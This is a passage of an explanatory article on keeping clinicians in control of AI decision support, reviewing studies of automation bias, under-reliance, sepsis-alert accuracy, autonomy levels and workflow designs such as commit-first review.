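# Keeping clinicians in control of AI decision support: interface design and staff training

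## What AI decision support tells a clinician and what supervising it means

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a decision about care. The term predates the current wave of artificial intelligence and covers many tools that are not AI. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US medical device regulator, includes reminders, order sets (ready-made bundles of orders for one condition) and drug interaction warnings. Hospitals and clinics now also use AI models that estimate a patient's risk from the record, mark suspicious areas on a scan or write out a suggested treatment, but the clinician still makes the decision and is responsible for it.

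That arrangement shifts the clinician's work from making decisions to reviewing a machine's output, according to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). AHRQ calls the clinician the "final filter" and cautions that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. How well clinicians review the output depends a good deal on what the screen shows and what they have learned to do with it.

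### What AI tools inherited from rules

Older clinical decision support runs on rules that people wrote by hand. Each rule shows an alert whenever the record meets a set condition, such as a new prescription that conflicts with a recorded allergy. The rule can't account for the clinician's reasons for the order. The allergy entry may be a mistake, or the patient may have taken the drug for years without trouble. So the alert usually interrupts the order but includes a button to proceed anyway. AI tools have kept both the interrupting alert and the override, which is a clinician's decision to depart from what the system recommends. A rule that fires on every match also fires for many patients who need nothing done, and clinicians pay less and less attention to it, a decline known as alert fatigue.

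Rules can work well within narrow bounds. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built decision trees for some common conditions into its electronic record in 2019 and 2020. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within 12 months, though other quality work at the clinics also contributed. The trees gave little help with the wide variety of patients outside those conditions, and Penda later used a language model to fill that gap.

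### Three kinds of output

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and delays in treatment lead to deaths. The Epic Sepsis Model, built into a widely used American electronic health record, produces a risk score for it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. Version 2 uses the patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medications and procedures. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and an alert appears when the score passes a threshold chosen by the hospital. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. After an alert, the clinician still has to decide whether this patient's fast pulse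 and raised white cell count come from an infection or something else, and then whether to start antibiotics and fluids, watch the patient more closely, call a senior colleague or leave things as they are.

In German breast screening, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, and if either finds something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall her. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the software's vendor, followed the use of an AI viewer at 12 sites. The software tags examinations that the model rates as highly unsuspicious as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For examinations that the model rates as highly suspicious, the software at first shows nothing. The radiologist reads the images, and only if she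 calls them unsuspicious does an alert appear, with a mark on the region in question, which she must accept or reject. This second feature is a commit-first workflow, in which the clinician records a judgement before seeing the AI output. The "normal" tag, by contrast, is there before she opens the images.

Among 260,739 women in the AI group, the alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the marks, and 204 of those women had cancer. These counts don't show how many of the 1,156 rejected marks were correct. The "normal" tag also needs supervision, since radiologists sent 8,032 examinations with that tag to the conference anyway, which led to 20 cancer diagnoses. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations with the tag and 30 seconds for those with no classification. Easier images may explain the whole difference, or the tag may have led radiologists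 to read faster. Eisemann and colleagues could measure reading times only in the AI group, so they could not determine which explanation is correct.

The third kind of output is written advice from a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o, an LLM from OpenAI, which funded the study by Korom and colleagues and provided several of its authors. The users are mostly clinical officers, who have completed three years of training and a supervised year and see patients on their own. When an officer finishes typing in a key field, such as the diagnosis, and moves to the next, the software sends the model the notes so far, a summary of local guidelines and examples of good responses. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer may open or ignore. Red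 is a pop-up that she has to view and acknowledge before she can continue, after which she may change her plan or keep it. She has to decide whether the advice applies to her patient.

Most of the advice is sound, which makes the rest harder to spot. In a randomized trial of the same tool, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had an expert panel rate 1,000 outputs that had come with a red alert (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The panel found 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. About one in 24 of the red alerts an officer sees would therefore come with bad advice, and the colour would not distinguish it from the good advice. Fluent, assured wording may also convey more confidence than the output deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls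 this concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

### Right and wrong reliance in one case

In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, describes a four-month-old boy who came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but AI Consult showed a yellow box advising her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. This is an example of appropriate reliance, which means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. Njeri treated the software's advice as a prompt to examine the child rather than as a diagnosis, and she based the referral on what she heard.

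If Njeri had attributed the heart rate to the fever and sent the boy home despite the box's advice, that would have been under-reliance, which means rejecting or discounting correct advice. If the box had recommended an antibiotic he did not need and she had prescribed it, she would have made a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice from the system. If she had not prescribed it, her reliance would again have been appropriate.

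An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, an officer who used to listen to the chest of every feverish infant might stop doing so when the system shows a green tick. The missing prompt must cause the failure. Njeri says she would have missed the murmur on any other day, but a miss without the tool is an ordinary diagnostic error. To count omission errors, researchers therefore have to compare clinicians with and without the tool. If the officer stops listening to chests for long enough, she may also lose the skill. This loss of unaided ability after regular use of AI is called deskilling.

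Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, underlies commission and omission errors. Aviation researchers described it first, and *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed the evidence with a focus on health care. A single mistake cannot establish this tendency, which spans many decisions, because a careful clinician may weigh wrong advice properly and still find it convincing. The bias occurs even with simple alerts. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%.

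A hospital cannot tell from an acceptance rate alone whether clinicians rely on a tool appropriately, because it also needs to know which advice was wrong. Clinicians who accept 95% of the advice are doing well if the other 5% was wrong, but badly if they accepted wrong advice along with the right. In the Kenyan trial, a panel identified the wrong advice afterwards. In a test or training session, the organisers can know beforehand by using a seeded error, a wrong output inserted deliberately to see whether clinicians catch it.

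### Counting hits and false alarms

Four measures describe how good a score or a flag is, and three of them can be calculated directly from a table of counts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined 31,951 hospital stays near Boston during which the Epic model was in silent running, meaning it ran on live data without showing its outputs to the treating clinicians. They counted a score of 25 or more as a flag.

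| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 650 | 3,832 | 4,482 |
| Not flagged | 399 | 27,070 | 27,469 |
| All stays | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

The counts in the column for patients without sepsis (3,832 and 27,070) are calculated from Tuttle and colleagues' percentage and are accurate to within about 15 stays.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 650 of 1,049, or 62%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag, here 87.6%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 650 of 4,482, or 14.5%. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the event. Calibration cannot be calculated from a table of flags, because flags do not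 include the predicted risks.

Although specificity was 87.6%, there were about six false alerts for every true one because sepsis occurred in only 3.3% of stays. For a given sensitivity and specificity, Bayes' rule gives the exact relation between how common a condition is and the share of alerts that are correct, the positive predictive value (PPV). PPV also depends on the unit of counting. When Tuttle and colleagues judged the model's predictions hour by hour instead of once per stay, PPV fell to about 4%. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse sees during a shift.

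### What supervision requires of a person

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that, to reduce a system's risks, the person overseeing it needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and the intention to do the job. Clinicians usually have the intention. At the bedside, the other requirements amount to four conditions: seeing the output in time, having information that the output does not contain, being able to judge the output, and having the power to act differently.

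Penda learned from an early design of AI Consult that advice can come too late to be used. The design ran the check only when the patient was leaving for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the officer had often explained the plan, and taking it back in front of the patient was awkward, so good advice went unused. Sepsis leaves even less time. In the stays that the Epic model flagged before onset, onset came a median of two hours after the flag. For critical, time-sensitive decisions, FDA doubts that a clinician would have enough time to review the basis of a recommendation.

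Institutions most easily forget the second condition. Njeri could check the yellow box because she could examine the child with a stethoscope, while the model had only her typed notes. The gap in information can be just as wide in imaging. The commercial system described in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* processes mammograms without earlier examinations or clinical information, so a radiologist can add information by comparing this year's image with the last one. A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs can still catch a bad inference from them, but cannot catch a wrong input, such as a blood pressure entered for the wrong patient.

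Judging an output takes clinical knowledge and some knowledge of the tool. A doctor who reads a sepsis score of 60 as a 60% risk is misjudging it, however good she is at treating sepsis. When a tool marks images, a high score for an examination does not guarantee that the mark sits on the cancer (*Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*), so the radiologist has to assess the score and the location separately. Missing data also matters, and FDA recommends that the output identify missing or unexpected input values for the patient.

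To have the power to act otherwise, a clinician needs controls that work and the freedom to use them. Sterz and colleagues call controls that only seem to make a difference "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. AI Consult appears to pass this test, since an officer may acknowledge a red alert and keep her plan. During the 2025 rollout, however, Penda tracked how often each officer left a visit "in red" and sent her the figure and her rank among her colleagues. Penda had a fair reason, because its reviewers had found the red alerts generally good and often ignored. But the figure counts justified refusals and neglected warnings alike, so an officer who knows her rank may hesitate to refuse an alert even when she could defend doing so. Lack of choice may also affect how people see their own role. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing drones in which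 participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than those who had one.

A signature is not evidence that any of these conditions holds. For example, a hospital might tie its sepsis score to a standing protocol. At 02:10 the score of a patient on a surgical ward passes the threshold, and a nurse takes blood cultures and starts an antibiotic. At 06:30, four hours too late to affect that decision, a doctor covering four wards opens a form headed "AI recommendation reviewed" and signs it. She is in an office two floors away, and the form shows her the score and the same pulse, temperature and white cell count that the model used, but not the surgeon's remark that he expected a fever after this operation. She takes the score of 31 for a 31% chance of sepsis, because nobody has told her that only about one alert in seven is right. The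 form has a single button, "Confirm", and to object she would have to telephone the head of the sepsis programme about a dose that the patient has already had. The record still contains a doctor's name, a time and the word "reviewed". Sending her the form at 02:11 would fix the delay but not the other three problems.

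## How clinicians err when they follow or ignore AI advice

A clinician who sees AI advice in time and is free to refuse it can still err by accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice. Researchers have studied these errors mostly with written cases and archived images, where they know the right answer and can choose which advice will be wrong. Much less evidence comes from the care of real patients, and it does not always match the experimental results.

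### Wrong advice for trained doctors

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how doctors use an LLM's advice when some of it is wrong. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual reference works. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted it.

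Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The mean score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the seeded errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The researchers also scored each participant's first-choice diagnosis. According to MedPath, a site that reposts trial registrations, the most accurate diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative nine and a wrong one none. Mean scores were 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with the seeded errors, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 percentage points.

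These averages understate the effect of a single bad recommendation, because three of the six cases in the error group came with sound advice. If the physicians did as well on those cases as the control group did, their scores on the other three fell by about 28 points each. The fall was presumably larger among physicians who read the bad advice. But few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong half the time. At the Kenyan trial's rate of about one bad output in 24, a fall of 28 points per bad recommendation would lower the average score by just over one point. Rare errors may be harder to catch, however, because a doctor who has just read 20 good recommendations has less reason to check the next.

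The trial was also small, with results for 44 participants, although its protocol, *Trust or Verify*, lists an enrolment of 50. Twenty hours of training did not prevent the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced them.

Qazi and colleagues compared flawed advice with error-free advice but had no group working without an LLM, so the study leaves open the biggest question, which is whether physicians do better with the tool than without it. If physicians on their own would have scored 85%, the flawed advice lowered their scores and the error-free advice didn't raise them. If they would have scored 73%, the error-free advice helped and the flawed advice made no difference. If they would have scored 60%, even a tool that was wrong in half the cases helped. The results fit all three possibilities, and a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool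 needs to know which is true.

### Would any wrong information do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any inaccurate information would do similar harm. On this view, a mistaken colleague or an outdated textbook could have lowered the scores just as much, so the trial shows that diagnosis depends on good information, not that doctors defer too much to machines. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give clinicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a person.

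Some experiments have come close to this. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies that each included at least 30 health professionals. In two of them, clinicians accepted advice more often when they believed it came from another person. Labelling advice as "AI" therefore doesn't seem to make clinicians more likely to accept it, and may make them less likely to. This partly supports the objection. Qazi and colleagues demonstrated commission errors, but their design could not isolate automation bias as the cause.

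A wrong drug does the same harm whether software or a colleague suggested it, but a hospital needs to know why clinicians accepted the advice to choose a remedy. If they trust software too much, the hospital can try to lower their trust. But clinicians who struggle to recognise plausible wrong information from any source need better ways to check it, because lower trust would also lead them to reject good advice. Unlike a colleague, software can also repeat one mistake for every similar patient in every clinic that uses it.

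Another reason not to blame the tool for every error that matches its advice is that the clinician might have made the same error alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced diagnostic suggestions for every consultation, but a random draw decided whether the doctor saw them. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 38.8% of consultations if it was hidden and 55.8% if it was visible, after adjustment.

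Attributing all agreement with wrong suggestions (55.8%) to the tool could overstate its effect, because a misleading case can lead a doctor and a model to the same mistake. Seeing the suggestion added an estimated 17 percentage points, and with so few doctors, even that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09).

The study also compared doctors working with and without the assistant, which Qazi and colleagues did not do. Doctors included the right diagnosis among up to three answers in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, so the tool helped even though it was imperfect. That result probably overstates the tool's benefit. The doctors working without it could not look anything up, though they could in an ordinary clinic, and one of the study's authors is affiliated with the manufacturer.

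Jackson and colleagues conclude, citing one study, that clinicians can perform worse with AI advice than without it when the advice is wrong often enough and they trust it strongly. In their review, wrong advice lowered performance in nine of ten studies. Clinicians still showed some resistance, agreeing with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones and feeling less confident after most wrong advice.

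### How far experience protects

An earlier experiment, published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, although the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

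| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was correct. Experience made a difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the very experienced readers gave the wrong category more than half the time. Like the Pakistani trial, this study compared wrong advice with right advice, so it does not show how the radiologists would have rated the images with no suggestion. The suggestions were also correct ten times in a row and then wrong in 30% of cases, which is an unusual pattern for a product.

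Later work has supported the protective effect of experience but found that experts also tend to be harder to persuade when the advice is right. Jackson and colleagues describe two studies in which experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice, and one in which more self-confident clinicians were less susceptible to it. In four of the five studies that measured attitudes, experts trusted the AI less or found it less helpful, and in half of the ten studies that measured behaviour, they agreed with it less often.

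The two effects work against each other, which may explain the mixed results for performance. Nine studies in the review found that AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six found that non-experts gained more, and two found that experts did. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on how good the clinician is relative to the tool. A specialist who is already better than the software has little to gain from its advice and may do worse by following it, while a trainee may gain a lot. Experts' lower trust is therefore reasonable on average, but the review found that clinicians often could not tell which particular recommendations to refuse.

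### Right advice that goes unused

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied under-reliance on AI among 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from the records of 324 past patients at Stanford. Sometimes they saw only the image, and sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions or both. The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, used only the image and gave a probability for each finding. The radiologists reported their own probability with a slider and said whether the finding needed treatment or follow-up. Five chest specialists supplied the reference answers, so accuracy here means agreement with experts.

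A common measure of such predictions is the AUC, the chance that a patient with the finding gets a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AI's AUC was 0.85, better than that of 78% of the radiologists. When Agarwal and colleagues statistically combined the AI's predictions with the radiologists' readings, the AUC rose to 0.88. Yet seeing the predictions made the radiologists no more accurate on average, even though it moved their estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's. Clinical history, which the AI was not given, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0%.

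Radiologists' average performance did not change because gains in some cases offset losses in others. They improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, or when they had been unsure themselves. They got worse when the AI was uncertain, or when they had already been confident that the finding was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence. Let O be the odds of a finding after the radiologist has looked at the image, so that a probability of 20% gives odds of 1 to 4. Let L be the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how many times more common its output is among patients with the finding than among patients without it. The radiologist's final odds are then:

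final odds = Lᵇ × Oᵈ

The radiologist gives weight b to the AI's evidence and weight d to her own. If she reasoned perfectly, both weights would be 1, and L would include only what the AI adds to her own reading. In the model that fitted the radiologists best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI's evidence "automation neglect", the reverse of automation bias.

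Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 20%, and the AI's output is eight times as common in patients with the finding as in those without it. If the AI's evidence is entirely new to her, the odds should rise from 1:4 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. With the estimated weights, she reaches only 34%, moving in the right direction but ignoring most of the information.

Now suppose the AI is responding to the same faint shadow she has already considered. Its output adds nothing, so she should stay at 20%. The radiologists in the study behaved as if the AI's evidence and their own were independent, so she would still move to 34%, counting the shadow twice. Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone can never make a radiologist's decisions worse than they would have been without the AI, because her estimate moves in the right direction, just not far enough. Double counting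 does the damage, because it can move her estimate in the wrong direction. When the AI's prediction lay between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, though correctly combining the prediction with their own evidence would have lowered them.

Neither unfamiliarity with the tool nor lack of effort seems enough to explain these results. The radiologists had seen 50 example X-rays with the AI's output and passed a comprehension check, and only 16% thought afterwards that the AI was inaccurate. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, but a separate analysis of the same data found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would. According to later work that Agarwal and colleagues cite, radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI.

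Physicians resist AI advice in some settings but not in others. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor describing symptoms of a possible heart problem. The physicians were randomly assigned to see either a white man or a Black woman deliver the same script. They answered four multiple-choice questions and could change each answer after receiving advice from GPT-4. For the first two questions they read a prepared response, and for the other two they could question the model themselves.

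After the advice, physicians' average score across all four questions rose from 47% to 65% for the white male patient and from 63% to 80% for the Black female patient. Much of the improvement came from the question on where to send the patient. Only 12% of physicians initially chose the reference answer, a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department, while 62% chose a stress test within two to three days. Many physicians were willing to change a decision they had already made.

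The trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the advice, because no group reconsidered its answers without GPT-4. The physicians also had to find a subtle abnormality on a heart tracing, while the model received a text summary that stated it. Goh and colleagues doubt that this explains the result. When they put the same question to a May 2024 version of ChatGPT, it sometimes recommended the stress test instead, so physicians who were equally open to persuasion could have reached the wrong answer.

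### When the pair beats the better of the two

A clinician and an AI tool together can do better than either alone only if the clinician corrects more of the tool's errors than she adds of her own. This is harder with a more accurate tool, because it leaves her fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overrule by mistake. Suppose she wrongly overrules the tool in 5% of the cases it gets right. If the tool is right in 90 of 100 cases, she adds 4.5 errors and must correct 45% of the tool's ten errors just to match its accuracy. If it is right in only 70, she adds 3.5 errors and must correct about 12% of its 30.

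In Dratsch's study, the suggestions were right for 28 of the later 40 mammograms, or 70%. At the rates in the table, inexperienced readers would have rated about 62% of those 40 images correctly, moderately experienced readers 64% and very experienced readers 71%. Only the very experienced readers would have done better than someone who copied every suggestion, by about one percentage point.

Studies of LLMs show a similar shortfall. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes, either with conventional resources alone or with an LLM as well. The median score was 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. On the same cases, the LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources (confidence interval 2 to 30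 points). *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls the results sobering for proponents of human–AI collaboration.

Physicians made better use of an LLM in decisions about treatment and testing. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a trial in which 92 practising physicians worked through five vignettes that revealed information in stages. Access to GPT-4 significantly improved physicians' scores, but those with access did not outperform the model alone.

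An essay in JAMA, quoted in Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than humans and AI together. The arithmetic above makes this likely for a very accurate tool, but not inevitable. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the AI beat most radiologists, but the statistical combination beat the AI alone because the radiologists' readings contained information that the AI's predictions lacked. The radiologists had both sources of information but combined them badly.

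Vignettes also put the clinician and AI model, working together, at a disadvantage, because the clinician has only the same written case as the model and cannot examine the patient. A vignette result can therefore be a fair measure of how clinicians weigh advice but a poor guide to whether a hospital could do without clinicians.

The choice of benchmark also matters. *Human-AI dyads need new evaluation models*, a summary of a 2026 paper by Rodman and Zwaan, recommends comparing the human-AI pair with human reasoning alone. This is the practical comparison when a clinician has to make the decision anyway. The treatment trial succeeded by that standard, although clinicians using the model did no better than the model alone. Comparing the pair with whichever does better alone, the clinician or the AI, tests whether the clinician's involvement improves the decision or whether some cases could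 go to the AI alone.

### With real patients

Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical environments. Most of the others used images, 12 used a simulated AI and three used an LLM. Only one followed clinicians' decisions over time, for two weeks, and none gave clinicians feedback on how well they were using the tool. In practice, a clinician may learn over several months which alerts to distrust, or may stop checking. Time pressure also changes behaviour. In one experiment, a time limit lowered clinicians' unaided performance, while those with an AI relied on it and maintained their performance. This reliance is useful when the AI is right, but the time limit leaves clinicians little chance to discover when it is wrong.

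Jackson and colleagues point to two trials in live care in which clinicians rejected AI recommendations that conflicted with their own first judgement, and patient outcomes did not change. One trial tested a model to guide the prevention of blood clots in hospitalized children, and the other tested AI support for triage in emergency departments. The rejections look like under-reliance, but the unchanged outcomes do not prove it, since the clinicians may have been right to refuse. The red alerts that Penda's officers ignored are clearer evidence of under-reliance, because reviewers had judged those alerts generally good.

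The German radiologists also deferred to AI less readily than those in Dratsch's experiment, rejecting about half of the AI marks that conflicted with their own reading. But they committed to a reading before seeing the AI's marks, whereas Dratsch's readers saw the AI's suggestion while deciding.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether physicians in live care copied the chatbot's text directly. The trial compared notes by physicians who had a report from the chatbot with notes by those who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the notes apart, and there were no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The paper presents this as compelling evidence that physicians did not adopt the chatbot's text directly. However, the notes would also look alike if physicians had hardly used the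 report, and a few copied errors would barely change the overall pattern.

Measures of agreement also miss some of the ways a tool can help. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of trust, acceptance and accuracy on the AI's own task often fail to show when a tool is useful to clinicians. For example, a study that scored only whether Njeri's diagnosis matched the software's would have missed the value of the yellow box.

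Live trials have shown benefits where the AI points to something the clinician can inspect at once, such as a spot it marks during a colonoscopy. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* cites an analysis of 43 clinical trials in which doctors found more polyps during colonoscopy with AI than without it. Finding more polyps does not by itself show that patients fared better.

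There is also evidence that accepting wrong advice harms patients, though most of it predates current AI. Machines that record the heart's electrical activity have long printed an automated interpretation with the tracing. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease, describes a study of interpretations that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

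## Dividing the work between clinician and AI

The machines that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation were designed to print their interpretation with the tracing, where clinicians could read it before forming their own view. Before anyone designs a screen for an AI tool, the hospital has to decide what the tool may do without a clinician's consent, and whether the clinician judges the case before or after seeing the output. These decisions affect which errors reach the patient and how much time the tool takes during a shift.

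### Five levels of autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) divides clinical AI into five levels, from A0, where the system only supplies information, to A4, where it manages care and adapts over time. Dosing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, can illustrate all five. Clinicians adjust the dose using a blood test called the INR, because too little warfarin leaves the patient at risk of a clot and too much can cause bleeding.

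| Level | A warfarin task at this level | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Show recent INR results beside the doses | Decides on the dose and writes the order |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommend cutting the weekly dose by 10% | Accepts or rejects the advice and writes the order |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepare an order for the lower dose | Authorizes or rejects this order |
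| A3, bounded delegated action | Change the dose by up to 10% if the INR is slightly out of range, and refer all other cases | Sets the limits in advance and handles the referred cases |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Run the treatment for months, choosing doses and test dates and revising the plan | Supervises the service, not each dose |

From A2 upwards, the system prepares actions as well as recommending them. Liu and Liu require the clinician's authorization at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A doctor who writes a warfarin order herself has to think about the dose, at least briefly, but she can release a prepared order with one click. If she does that without reading it, the tool is working at A3 even though she signed the order.

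From A3 upwards, the system acts without anyone authorizing each case as it arises. In January 2026, Utah began a 12-month pilot of a system that renews prescriptions for 192 common drugs, according to Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*. A physician oversees the first 250 renewals, after which nobody reviews individual decisions. That would make it A3, because the system acts alone within a narrow task. Sara Gerke, a law professor who co-wrote a paper on the pilot, objects that people's health changes all the time and that clinicians need to stay involved. Utah has since drafted a law that draws a similar line, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft separates systems that need a provider's "affirmative decision" before any clinical action from systems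 that act before a provider reviews the case.

Liu and Liu assign a level to each task and action within a workflow, not to a product. For example, the same warfarin software could display results for every patient, prepare orders for most and adjust doses on its own for a few stable patients. A hospital therefore needs to list each thing the tool does, its level, and the conditions under which staff will lower that level or suspend the tool. Liu and Liu present the scheme as a proposal and say that independent researchers still have to test whether different people would assign the same levels. They also treat greater autonomy as optional, so a tool may stay at A1 or A2 permanently.

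The American Medical Association took a similar position in a framework released in October 2026. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, quotes its central principle, that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance".

### Six ways to arrange the work

The level determines what the system may do, but a hospital can still arrange the work around it in several ways. The table compares six.

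| Workflow | Steps | Error it mainly reduces | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI gives its output. The clinician reads it, studies the case and decides. | Findings the clinician would have missed | Low, since she starts from a draft |
| Clinician first (commit-first) | The clinician records a judgement. The output appears. She keeps or changes her answer. | Commission and omission errors | A full unaided judgement for every case, plus a comparison |
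| Simultaneous display | The output stays beside the case while the clinician works. | Findings the clinician would have missed | Low, though the output competes for her attention |
| AI as critic | The clinician writes a plan. The AI comments on it. She revises or keeps it. | Gaps and slips in her own plan | Low if the AI comments only when it finds a problem |
| Sorting by risk | The AI scores every case. High-risk cases get more or earlier human attention. | Misses in high-risk cases | Usually a saving |
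| Deferral | The AI decides the cases it is sure of and passes the rest to a clinician. | AI errors in cases where it is unsure | The largest saving |

*AI first* and *simultaneous display* carry the same risk because in both, the clinician sees the output before deciding. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) calls a workflow "concurrent" if the output is available from the start and "sequential" if the clinician reviews the case first. The Spanish doctors in the study by Cusacovich and colleagues worked concurrently, because suggestions appeared while they were still questioning the patient.

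A commit-first workflow reduces commission errors because the clinician already has an answer to compare with the advice. It also reduces omission errors, since she has to examine the case whether or not the system prompts her. The record then holds her first answer, the AI's output and her final decision, so the hospital can check whether she improved her answers when she changed them. But a clinician who has written down an answer may defend it and reject correct advice.

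Penda's AI Consult works as a critic, commenting on what the officer has already typed. A critic leaves the clinician in charge of the plan and can stay silent when it finds nothing wrong. However, it may adopt her framing of the case. If she has written "viral infection", a model that only checks whether the treatment suits a viral infection will not help a child who has pneumonia.

### AI first or clinician first

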